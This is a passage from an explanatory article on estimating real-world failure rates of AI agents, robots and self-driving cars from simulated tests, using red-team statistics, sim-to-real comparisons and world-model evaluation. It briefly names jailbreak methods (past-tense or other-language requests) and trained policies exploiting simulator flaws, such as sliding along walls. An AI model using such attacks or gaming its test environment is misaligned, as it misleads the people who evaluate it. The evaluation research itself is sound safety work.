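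Importance weighting weights each simulated failure by P(x)/Q(x), the task type's share of live work divided by its share of simulated tasks. This is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for log cleaning and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for migrations. If another agent fails in 8 of 8,000 cleaning tasks and 20 of 2,000 migrations, its raw failure rate is 28 in 10,000, or 0.28%. The weighted estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 20 × 2)/10,000 = 0.46%, which is the rate the company should expect from the live mix.

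When a test produces no failures, the weighted estimate is zero, but the company can still limit the deployment rate by multiplying the zero-failure limit by the largest weight. If no kind of task is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate can't be more than twice the simulated rate. The limit is then 2 × 0.03% = 0.06%, compared with 20% from the inequality.

The method requires every real situation to have some chance of appearing in the test. For the unfamiliar databases, the weight would be 0.05/0, which is undefined. A very small chance satisfies the requirement but gives a poor estimate. If one simulated run in 10,000 involved such a database, that run would have a weight of 500. A deletion in it would add five percentage points to the estimated failure rate, while a clean run would add nothing.

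### Making rare dangers common

Testers can also choose Q so that dangerous situations come up often. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes importance sampling in automated driving as sampling from a distribution that overrepresents the rare event. The weights then restore the true proportions.

Crashes are a good example because they are rare. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile). By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about a million miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than they do.

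*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that finds crashes faster. At each moment, it identifies the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest danger. It multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others drive normally.

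Suppose a driver would naturally cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulator raises this to once in ten. A crash after one such manoeuvre then counts as one-thousandth of a crash, and a crash after two counts as one-millionth. Because the weights multiply from step to step, errors in the assumed probabilities multiply too. Errors in learned world models can also build up over a long simulation run.

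In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed an unscripted fault. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the system planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

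The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. With human drivers in every vehicle, the simulator produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, very close to the real 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. But the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning. They also gave the system the true positions of other vehicles instead of making it detect them with sensors, so the crash rate leaves out any crash caused by failing to see something. The researchers name the lack of simulated sensors and of realistic human behaviour as the two main gaps. Neither is likely to account for a factor of 1,000, so the conclusion still holds for a system this unsafe. It would be much harder to draw a conclusion about a system that appeared slightly safer than a human driver.

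The simulator may also miss some dangerous manoeuvres, because it estimates danger with a model of a human driver instead of the system under test, and a self-driving system may fail where a human would have no difficulty. The simulator therefore still includes some natural driving, so that unexpected failures have a chance to appear.

The maintenance company could do the same with its combination of a full disk, an expired credential and a half-finished backup. Suppose the combination occurs in one live task in 100,000, and the company stages it 5,000 times. If the agent deletes live data in 50 of those runs, or 1%, the combination should cause about one deletion in ten million live tasks. As with the blackmail rate, this result is reliable only if the estimate of how often the situation arises is reliable.

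### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

All these methods assume that the agent fails equally often in matching simulated and real situations. A company can check this by running some tasks in both settings. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses such pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated results:

corrected mean = mean of all simulated results + mean of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

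If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, the second term is negative and cancels the error on average. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is, as long as the testers draw the paired and unpaired situations from the same mix as deployment.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this to a robot arm. They trained a control program to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, then tested it on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). In a typical draw of 60 objects, the real arm averaged 0.246 and the simulated arm 0.188. The simulated arm averaged 0.174 on another 700 objects. Its scores on the first 60 were 0.058 too low on average, so adding 0.058 to 0.174 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23.

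Adding the simulations made the estimate more precise. The 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with the simulations included. By the researchers' measure, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%, and by over 20% for a second control program.

Adding simulations narrows the interval only up to a point. The researchers repeated the second program's simulations up to 50,000 times, and the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 real trials. In another experiment, the arm nearly always succeeded in reality, with an average score of 0.983, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, and the differences between them varied more than the real scores did, so adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

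The extra simulated objects are a weak point because the method assumes that all objects come from a single source, and these came from a public collection instead of the researchers' own 120 objects. For the second program, the simulated score was 0.820 on the researchers' objects and 0.772 on the extra ones, which suggests that the extra ones may have been harder. The correction can't remove that difference, because the researchers ran no real trials with the extra objects.

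*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for matched pairs. It trains a neural network on data from simulations, older versions of the system and other places to predict real results, then corrects the predictions using a separate set of real trials. In driving and robot experiments, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, which narrows a typical confidence interval by about a fifth.

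Neither method helps the maintenance company much, because none of its simulated runs failed. Suppose the company also runs 300 real tasks on disposable copies of customers' servers, and none of them fail either. The corrected estimate is zero, but by the rule of three the real failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The 10,000 simulated runs don't lower that limit, because simulated results that are all the same can't help predict which real tasks will fail. These methods work best for failures that are common enough to appear in the real trials.

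### What red-team tests can prove

Developers also test language models by red teaming, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour, often with a fixed set of hostile prompts. Kaur sets out three conditions for inferring safety in deployment from such a test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance (statistical sufficiency). The test inputs must represent those in deployment (distributional validity). The model must also behave well beyond the test prompts, rather than having only learned to refuse certain phrasings (structural generalisation).

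For the first condition, Kaur calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful response:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

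AdvBench, a widely used test suite, has 520 hostile prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level, but none can rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model produces harm 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites would detect the difference only 15% to 59% of the time.

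To examine the second condition, Kaur compared the wording of two suites with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a common measure of similarity, prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. The suites therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison can't establish whether they represent real attacks because, as Kaur acknowledges, no large public collection of real attacks exists. These scores also can't be used in the total variation inequality, which requires the relative frequencies of situations, not the similarity of their wording.

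Kaur has no new measurements for the third condition and relies on published attacks, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense or in another language. The comparison of the eight suites is also rough, since one measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The sample-size calculations are the strongest part of the paper, and they don't depend on the published attacks or the comparison.

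Kaur's more useful suggestion is to make each trial more informative rather than run more trials. Suppose a skilled tester can provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign by that tester provokes no harm, the result is as informative as about 4,400 harmless replies in a fixed test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. These figures are illustrative. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the last reply. To estimate the 90%, testers need a model they know is unsafe. The deliberately careless maintenance agent required by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's method would work.

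### Multiplying by a safety factor

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) proposes a simpler correction, which is to multiply the failure rate p observed in simulation by a safety factor n to estimate the rate in deployment. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a complex environment.

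This is better than reporting the simulated rate as if it were the real one. But zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the maintenance company would forecast no deletions. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and recommend adversarial tests for rare failures. To correct the formula, though, the company should still multiply the upper limit instead of the observed rate. With a factor of 10, the limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3%, or 150 deletions a day.

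The choice of 10 also needs a justification, and Reid and colleagues don't provide a way to calculate the factor. One possible way is importance weighting, under which a factor of 10 is enough if no situation is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and the agent fails equally often in a given situation in both. If the agent fails up to three times as often in the same situation on a live server, the factor has to be 30.

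No fixed factor covers situations missing from the test, because they add to the failure rate instead of multiplying it. The unfamiliar databases raise the limit from 0.03% to 5.03%, so covering them would take a factor of about 168. After a million clean runs, it would take a factor of nearly 17,000. A factor of 1.5 can be too small even for an ordinary error. Offsetting the mistake in Sleipner A's simulated shear force would have taken a factor of about 1.9.

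The best basis for a factor is a record of how far past predictions were off. If the company's last five agents failed between two and six times as often on live servers as in the simulator, it would be reasonable to multiply the sixth agent's simulated failure rate by 10, as long as neither the agent nor its work had changed much. OpenAI has measured errors of this kind in its forecasts for chat models. A company without such a record should describe its factor as a guess.

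## Comparing simulated and physical trials of the same system

The paired trials that correct a simulated average can also show how often a system passes a trial in simulation but fails the matching real one. For the maintenance agent, engineers would set the same task from the same starting state in the simulator and on a disposable copy of a customer's server, then check both for unauthorised deletions.

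### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, a study of smart-home agents, define two measures for such pairs. Verdict fidelity (VF) is the probability that the two verdicts agree:

VF = P(real verdict = simulated verdict)

False clearance risk (FCR) is the probability that the system fails in the real setting, given that it passed in the simulator:

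FCR = P(real verdict = fail | simulated verdict = pass)

Suppose the engineers stage 200 difficult maintenance tasks and get these results:

| | Passes on the real server | Fails on the real server |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 30 | 10 |
| Fails in the simulator | 10 | 150 |

The verdicts agree in 180 of the 200 tasks, so verdict fidelity is 90%. But the simulator cleared only 40 tasks, and the agent failed 10 of those on the real server, so the false clearance risk is 25%. A company that releases an agent because it passed in simulation needs to know the false clearance risk.

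The false clearance risk can be low because the simulator clears almost nothing, or because testers drop every trial whose outcome is hard to judge. Zhan and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, "abstain", for missing or unreliable evidence. Both formulas exclude abstentions, but testers have to report how many there were.

The maintenance agent passed all 10,000 simulated tasks, so its false clearance risk is the share of those tasks that would end in an unauthorised deletion on real servers. Estimating that share requires trials on real servers.

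### The simulator and the lights

For their main comparison, Zhan and colleagues ran the same scenarios in SimuHome, a public simulator for smart-home agents, and in a home where Home Assistant, a home-automation program, controls commercial smart lights and door sensors. A fixed script issued the commands in these trials, so an AI agent's choices could not explain any differences.

The researchers used a camera to check the lights independently of the home's software. Before relying on it, they confirmed that it could tell on from off. The difference in brightness had to be at least 10 units and at least 20 times the usual fluctuation. Two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday, failed such checks, and the researchers discarded them.

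SimuHome passed all 240 trials with single lights, whichever of four definitions of success the researchers used. The real home gave a different answer for each definition:

| Definition of success | False clearances in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The software reports the new state as soon as the command returns | 240 |
| The software reports the new state at the chosen check time | 20 |
| The camera sees the new state at the chosen check time | 42 |
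| The light is in the new state once it has settled | 0 |

The 42 failures on camera all came from switching a light off and checking within a quarter of a second. The real lights were still on then, but they all went off soon afterwards. The false clearance risk for the same 240 trials is therefore 0%, 8%, 17.5% or 100%, depending on when and where the tester checks for success. SimuHome's developers found a similar effect within the simulator. According to Zhan and colleagues, waiting three seconds before grading raised one agent's success rate at changing lights from 44% to 62%.

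A short delay in turning off a lamp is harmless, but an agent that acts on a premature status report could do serious damage. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a backup, reads that it is complete, and deletes the original. If simulated backups finish instantly, this is always safe in the simulator. On a live server, the agent would destroy data whenever the backup was reported complete before the copying had finished. In a second home, Zhan and colleagues measured software that reported a change 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device made it. They also found a television that the software still listed as off about 160 seconds after someone had switched it on by other means.

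### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then asked whether earlier physical trials could predict later false clearances. Their calibration data came from nine sessions with 586 trials. They sorted these by the property tested, the path the command took and details such as whether the light was going on or off. For a category with n simulated passes and k real failures, they estimated the risk as:

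risk = (k + ½)/(n + 1)

Nine failures in 20 passes would give an estimate of 9.5/21, or about 45%. No failures in 20 passes would give about 2%, because the added half keeps the estimate above zero. The researchers set this risk profile before they ran the test.

For the test, they used a door sensor that switches a lamp on or off, a combination they had not yet measured with physical devices. The passes came from an intermediate setup that ran the real Home Assistant software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test examined whether a pass with virtual devices would hold with a real sensor and lamp. The camera recorded 7 failures in 36 trials over three sessions, and 31 in another 96 trials over eight sessions with curtains controlling the daylight. The lamp eventually reached the right state in every trial.

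The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Basis of the prediction | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
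| Failure rate for each path and check time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Measured delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Zhan and colleagues emphasise that the risk profile predicted failures better than the simple failure rates in all eleven sessions. However, a table of each device's measured delays did better than the profile in seven of the last eight. They suggest that such a table works best when conditions are stable, and that the profile may work better when they change. That is plausible, but three sessions in natural light are too few to establish it. The last eight sessions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because six of them produced the same sequence of twelve results. It is safer to conclude that physical measurements predicted the failures much better than trusting the simulated pass did. A company that has measured how long its own backups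 take may not need a more elaborate method.

### A second simulator and a live agent

Zhan and colleagues also compared SimuHome with another simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the earlier trials. S5-HES advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, so it can't evaluate a check at 50 milliseconds, and it returned no result in 40 trials. In the other 120, the two simulators always gave the same result. The camera had recorded failures in 21 of these, but both simulators had passed all 21.

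Requiring both simulators to pass a trial would have reduced the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but the whole reduction would have come from giving no verdict on a quarter of the trials. Because the simulators shared an assumption, their agreement was no evidence that the assumption was true.

The pattern was similar when an AI agent, rather than a script, chose the commands. The camera caught 12 failures in 32 trials, all when the agent switched a light off. But the paired design is harder to apply to agents, because they may act differently in the two settings. With one locally run language model, two custom-built agents followed the intended scenario in only 52% to 88% of simulated runs. One of them reached 100% after the researchers changed both the model and the service that ran it. If the maintenance agent deletes a file in one setting and archives it in the other, the engineers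 can't tell from a single pair whether the simulator or chance caused the difference. They would have to repeat the task several times in each setting and compare how often the agent deletes the file.

### What one house can establish

The 17.5% is not a general failure rate for smart homes, let alone simulators, because all the evidence on prediction comes from one home. Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in 200 trials at two other sites, an office and the second home. They attribute this to software that waits for a device's acknowledgement before reporting a change. The cameras at these sites couldn't measure delays of less than a second, so the trials can't show whether the brief failures seen in the first home also occurred there.

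Hundreds of trials were possible because the failures were harmless by design. Rare and serious failures are much harder to test this way. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 real trials without a failure to show that its false clearance risk is below one in 10,000. Paired trials are therefore better at finding faults in a simulator than at proving that a very low simulated failure rate will hold in physical trials.

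### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical trials of a car, using a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

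About 2% of 1,294 simulated encounters were unsafe. The researchers chose seven encounters, two unsafe and five safe, and ran them on the track a total of 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the eight runs that the simulator had predicted would be unsafe, five were, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it had predicted would be safe, one was unsafe.

Verdict fidelity was therefore 19/23 (83%), and the false clearance risk was 1/15 (about 7%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that risk is 0.2% to 32%, assuming the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were repeats of only five encounters.

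The false clearance was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, after keeping 5.85 metres away in the simulator. The simulated distance was greater than in one of the two encounters the researchers had classed as robustly safe. They had classed this encounter as marginal only because small changes to the pedestrian's timing made the simulated encounter unsafe. A single case can't prove much, but it suggests that testers should consider how close the conditions of a passed test are to those of known failures, as well as the safety margin in the test itself.

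A single track run was also an unreliable standard, since the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five repeats of one encounter. When Fremont and colleagues put the measured conditions of track runs back into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope. They concluded that simulation was useful for choosing track tests but not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

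### Similar failure rates, different failures

More recently, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) traced the errors to their causes in experiments with a small model car. Their paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tests two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a route around them.

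The researchers compared ordinary simulation with real driving and with two setups that combine them. In the first, called vehicle-in-the-loop, a real car drives while its software receives simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

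| System and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 |

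Across all 29 runs, the failure rate was 17% in simulation and 24% in reality. These rates are fairly close, but none of the five simulated failures happened in reality, and the simulator predicted none of the seven real ones. Of the 24 runs that passed in simulation, seven failed in reality, a false clearance risk of 29%. A safety factor of 1.5 would have covered the difference between the two failure rates, but it would not have identified any of the dangerous conditions.

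To find the cause of the four failures on the hard course, the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality. The simulator's sensor data had been too clean to reveal the system's problem with detecting obstacles.

The simulated car also travelled 30% too far under the same throttle commands, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of this movement error, yet the camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course, where the real car had no trouble. The movement error was the largest measured, but it therefore didn't determine whether the car passed or failed. Mixed-reality tests produced the same failure counts as the physical tests, but they need a real car and a place to drive it, so they can't replace thousands of simulated runs. The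 experiments also used a toy-sized car, simple indoor tracks and a simulator without photorealistic images. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and better simulators, though perhaps to a different degree.

### Whether simulators rank robots correctly

Robotics researchers more often ask whether the system that does better in simulation also does better in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and had nine navigation models cross it in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. They measured the correlation between simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated scores, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

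The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, but the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. In simulation, a model that used only a colour camera scored 0.69 and a model with a depth sensor scored 0.64. On the real robot, the camera model scored 0.44 and the depth-sensor model scored 0.59.

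Part of the explanation was that the models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. The simulated robot slid when it touched a wall, whereas the real robot stopped. Simulator errors like this are especially troublesome in tests of AI, because training in the simulator rewards a system for exploiting them.

Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings and kept those with the highest correlation. With sliding turned off, the correlation for success rose to 0.84, and the number of model pairs the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five. But they chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine models, so 0.84 probably overstates how well the simulator would predict a new model's success. The correlation was also highest with no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots move imprecisely. The researchers suspect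 that their model of those errors was wrong.

Papers on newer robot simulators report higher correlations between simulated and real results for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, from 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because they are based on fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for success rates in general manipulation, but 0.74 across all its tasks. In one task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the robot succeeded in every real trial and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation. *X2Real* takes its overall correlation of 0.84 for a score of partial progress as proof that the simulator is adequate for evaluating real robots. That conclusion is too strong, even for comparing robots, if the simulator is unreliable on some tasks.

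*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual correlation between simulated and real results can be unstable when the systems perform about equally well in reality, and does not directly measure whether the simulation ranks them correctly. It recommends rank-based measures, including one that penalises a wrong order more heavily when the real difference in performance is large.

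Even a perfect ranking of agents would not support a safety claim. Suppose three maintenance agents wrongly delete data in 1, 2 and 3 of every 10,000 simulated tasks, and in 10, 20 and 30 of every 10,000 live ones. The correlation between simulated and live rates is exactly 1, and the safest agent in simulation is also the safest in live use, but each live rate is ten times the simulated one. A company could use this simulator to choose between agents, but not to decide whether the best one is safe enough to release.

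### Properties that transfer poorly

The errors in these experiments came from different parts of the simulation: the speed of a lamp, the noise in a sensor, and the contact between a robot and a wall. Singh and colleagues point out that a simulator can look realistic and still model contact incorrectly.

Their survey singles out several properties that simulators need to represent when a system acts on physical equipment. One is timing, including delays, variation in those delays and missed deadlines. Another is the behavior of actuators, the parts that move or switch things, which have limited speed and force and respond late. Simulators also need to represent contact, which depends on friction and surface shape, and networks, which lose messages and slow down under load.

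These properties transfer poorly partly because programmers have good reasons to simplify them. Kadian and colleagues note that sliding along walls gives a human player smooth control. Similarly, a simulator with 100-millisecond steps runs faster than one with shorter steps. These simplifications matter only when a trial's verdict depends on them. In the smart-home trials, a lamp's final state transferred perfectly, but its state a tenth of a second after the command did not.

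Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which the claim can be no stronger than the evidence on the weakest relevant property. If the maintenance agent deletes files after checking a backup, for example, an exact copy of the permission rules would not make up for unrealistic backup times. The rule is useful because an average realism score would hide that weakness. The engineers must still recognise which properties matter, and paired trials are one of the few ways to discover a property they have overlooked.

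### Rules for virtual tests of vehicles

Vehicle regulators require evidence that a simulator is credible. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use virtual tests but requires them to assess the credibility of the tools. The assessment must cover what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what skills users need, and whether the tools suit the purpose. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires manufacturers to show that a simulation is valid for the scenario and how its results correlate with physical tests.

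The requirement to validate a simulator for a given scenario matters a great deal. On the easy course, the small car's simulator matched the physical results in all ten runs. A manufacturer that validated the simulator on that course and used it for the hard one would have missed every failure of the depth-sensor system. A regulator could guard against this by choosing some of the physical tests itself, particularly near the conditions where the simulated system starts to fail, and by asking for the number of false clearances as well as the correlation between simulated and physical results.

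Research has not yet established how much agreement between simulated and physical trials regulators should require. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list basic open questions about tests built around risky scenarios, including when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how a simulator's fidelity affects the safety claim. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 76% tried to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Even those studies don't establish which differences cause a wrong test result, so a developer can make a simulator measurably more realistic without knowing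 whether a pass in it has become more reliable.

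## Learned world models as test environments and as safety checks

People wrote the rules of the simulators in these comparisons, including what happens when a robot touches a wall or a lamp receives a command. Developers train a learned world model on recordings instead of writing its rules. They then use it either as a simulated world for testing an AI system or as a check on the system's actions before the system takes them.

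### Fitting a model to recorded experience

The training data consist of recorded steps, each containing an observation o, such as a camera image, the action a that followed, and the next observation o′. Given o and a, the model assigns a probability p(o′ | o, a) to each possible next observation. Training adjusts the model's parameters over millions of steps to raise the probability it assigns to what actually happened. The usual measure of error, or loss, is −log p(o′ | o, a), which is zero when the model predicted the correct observation with certainty. Because one image can't show what is behind a door, most world models also condense earlier observations and actions into an internal state, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

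Many recent world models predict video by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it in stages, guided by the earlier frames and the actions, until a picture remains. To make a longer video, they use the frames they have just generated as input for the next ones.

Suppose the maintenance company trains a world model on its server logs, which contain 2,000 deletions of staging volumes. None of those volumes held live data, so predicting that live data always survive fits the logs best. A programmer could make the same false assumption, but a reviewer could find it in the code, whereas in the trained model it is spread over millions of numbers. The model also gives no warning that its prediction is wrong when the agent deletes a shared volume. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit validity conditions, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions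 about its data and how well it generalises.

Training also gives little weight to rare disasters. If one deletion in 2,000 destroys live data and the model predicts one in 10,000, it understates the danger by a factor of five. Yet its average loss is only about 0.0004 higher than that of a perfect forecast, and slightly better predictions of routine log entries would lower the loss by more than that.

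A world model's training data can cover actions as thinly as situations. Driving data come mostly from human drivers, who rarely swerve towards a wall, so a model trained on the data has little basis for predicting what happens when a driving system swerves towards one. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. More simulated runs can't close it, just as they couldn't provide information about databases the simulator never generated.

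### Testing robots in generated video

Robot developers have a strong incentive to accept these risks because trials on physical robots take so much work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 such trials took 100 hours of human work. In a world model, the robot's policy (the program that turns images and instructions into movements) receives a starting image and chooses a movement. The world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot did the task. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop evaluation. Open-loop evaluation compares the model's predictions with a recording that the policy's choices can't change.

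In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tried closed-loop evaluation of policies for a two-armed robot. The team adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to predict the views from the robot's four cameras, given the current images and a sequence of planned arm positions. The team then ran eight versions of a policy in this simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored each eight-second video. Across these and later experiments, the team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

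The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. It used an image editor to change the background in a picture of the table or to add a toy or a new object, then built matching scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these kinds of change was 0.86. The world model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would reduce success the most and that extra toys on the table would reduce it the least.

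The safety tests used the same editing method. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, the robot shut it with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is a good use for a world model, because a simulated failure that also occurs on the real robot is a counterexample to a claim that the robot is safe. But the team did not report the false clearance risk. It found that contact with small objects was hard to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was holding another.

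### Imagined successes

A world model can also show a robot succeeding when it would really fail. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym paper, measured this with OpenVLA, a publicly available robot policy. The world model was trained partly on OpenVLA's runs, so the policy's normal movements were familiar to it. The researchers then added random noise to the movements to make them unfamiliar. They took the true success rates from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, so the results compare one simulator with another.

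| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "spatial" tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, "object" tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, "goal" tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, "long" tasks | 47% | 16% |
| With a little noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the world model preserved the ranking among the noisy policies, and the ranking of the tasks for the normal one. But it scored the normal policy below a noisy version that nearly always failed in LIBERO. Averaged over four kinds of task, the normal policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO but only 42% in the world model. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the two policies in the world model is uncertain, but even a tie would be a serious mistake. The published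 version of the paper, *WorldGym*, reports a high correlation between success in the world model and success on real robots.

Later models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four stages of a policy's training on opening and closing drawers. At the earliest stage, the policy never succeeded on a real robot, but it succeeded in 13.9% of the generated videos. At the latest stage, it succeeded 87.1% of the time on the robot and 69.4% in the videos. The average error was 15.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for WorldGym. The robot success rates come from separate trials, so they can't be used to identify which individual videos were wrong.

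These errors pull the scores towards the middle, which often leaves the ranking of policies intact. They are a problem for safety claims, however, because they inflate the scores of the worst policies the most.

Learned world models can show a robot succeeding when it should fail. The comparison model in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a robot completing a task after failing to grasp the object. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator, by adding training on the consequences of different actions. *MiraBench* (2026) changed tasks so that they should fail. One robot world model still showed success in 60% of 30 videos, while Wan2.1-14B, a general video generator, did so in none of 29. By the rule of three, Wan2.1-14B's true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

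Training a world model on more failures can make it more pessimistic without making it better at telling failure from success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) added new failures to the training data, and its world model became less optimistic by 12.4 percentage points, but the model's estimates fell for successful actions as well as failing ones. The paper's own method was better at separating successful actions from failing ones. But using that method's predictions to choose the best of several actions brought no statistically established benefit, and the hardware tests covered only two objects on one robot.

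### Realistic pictures and accurate predictions

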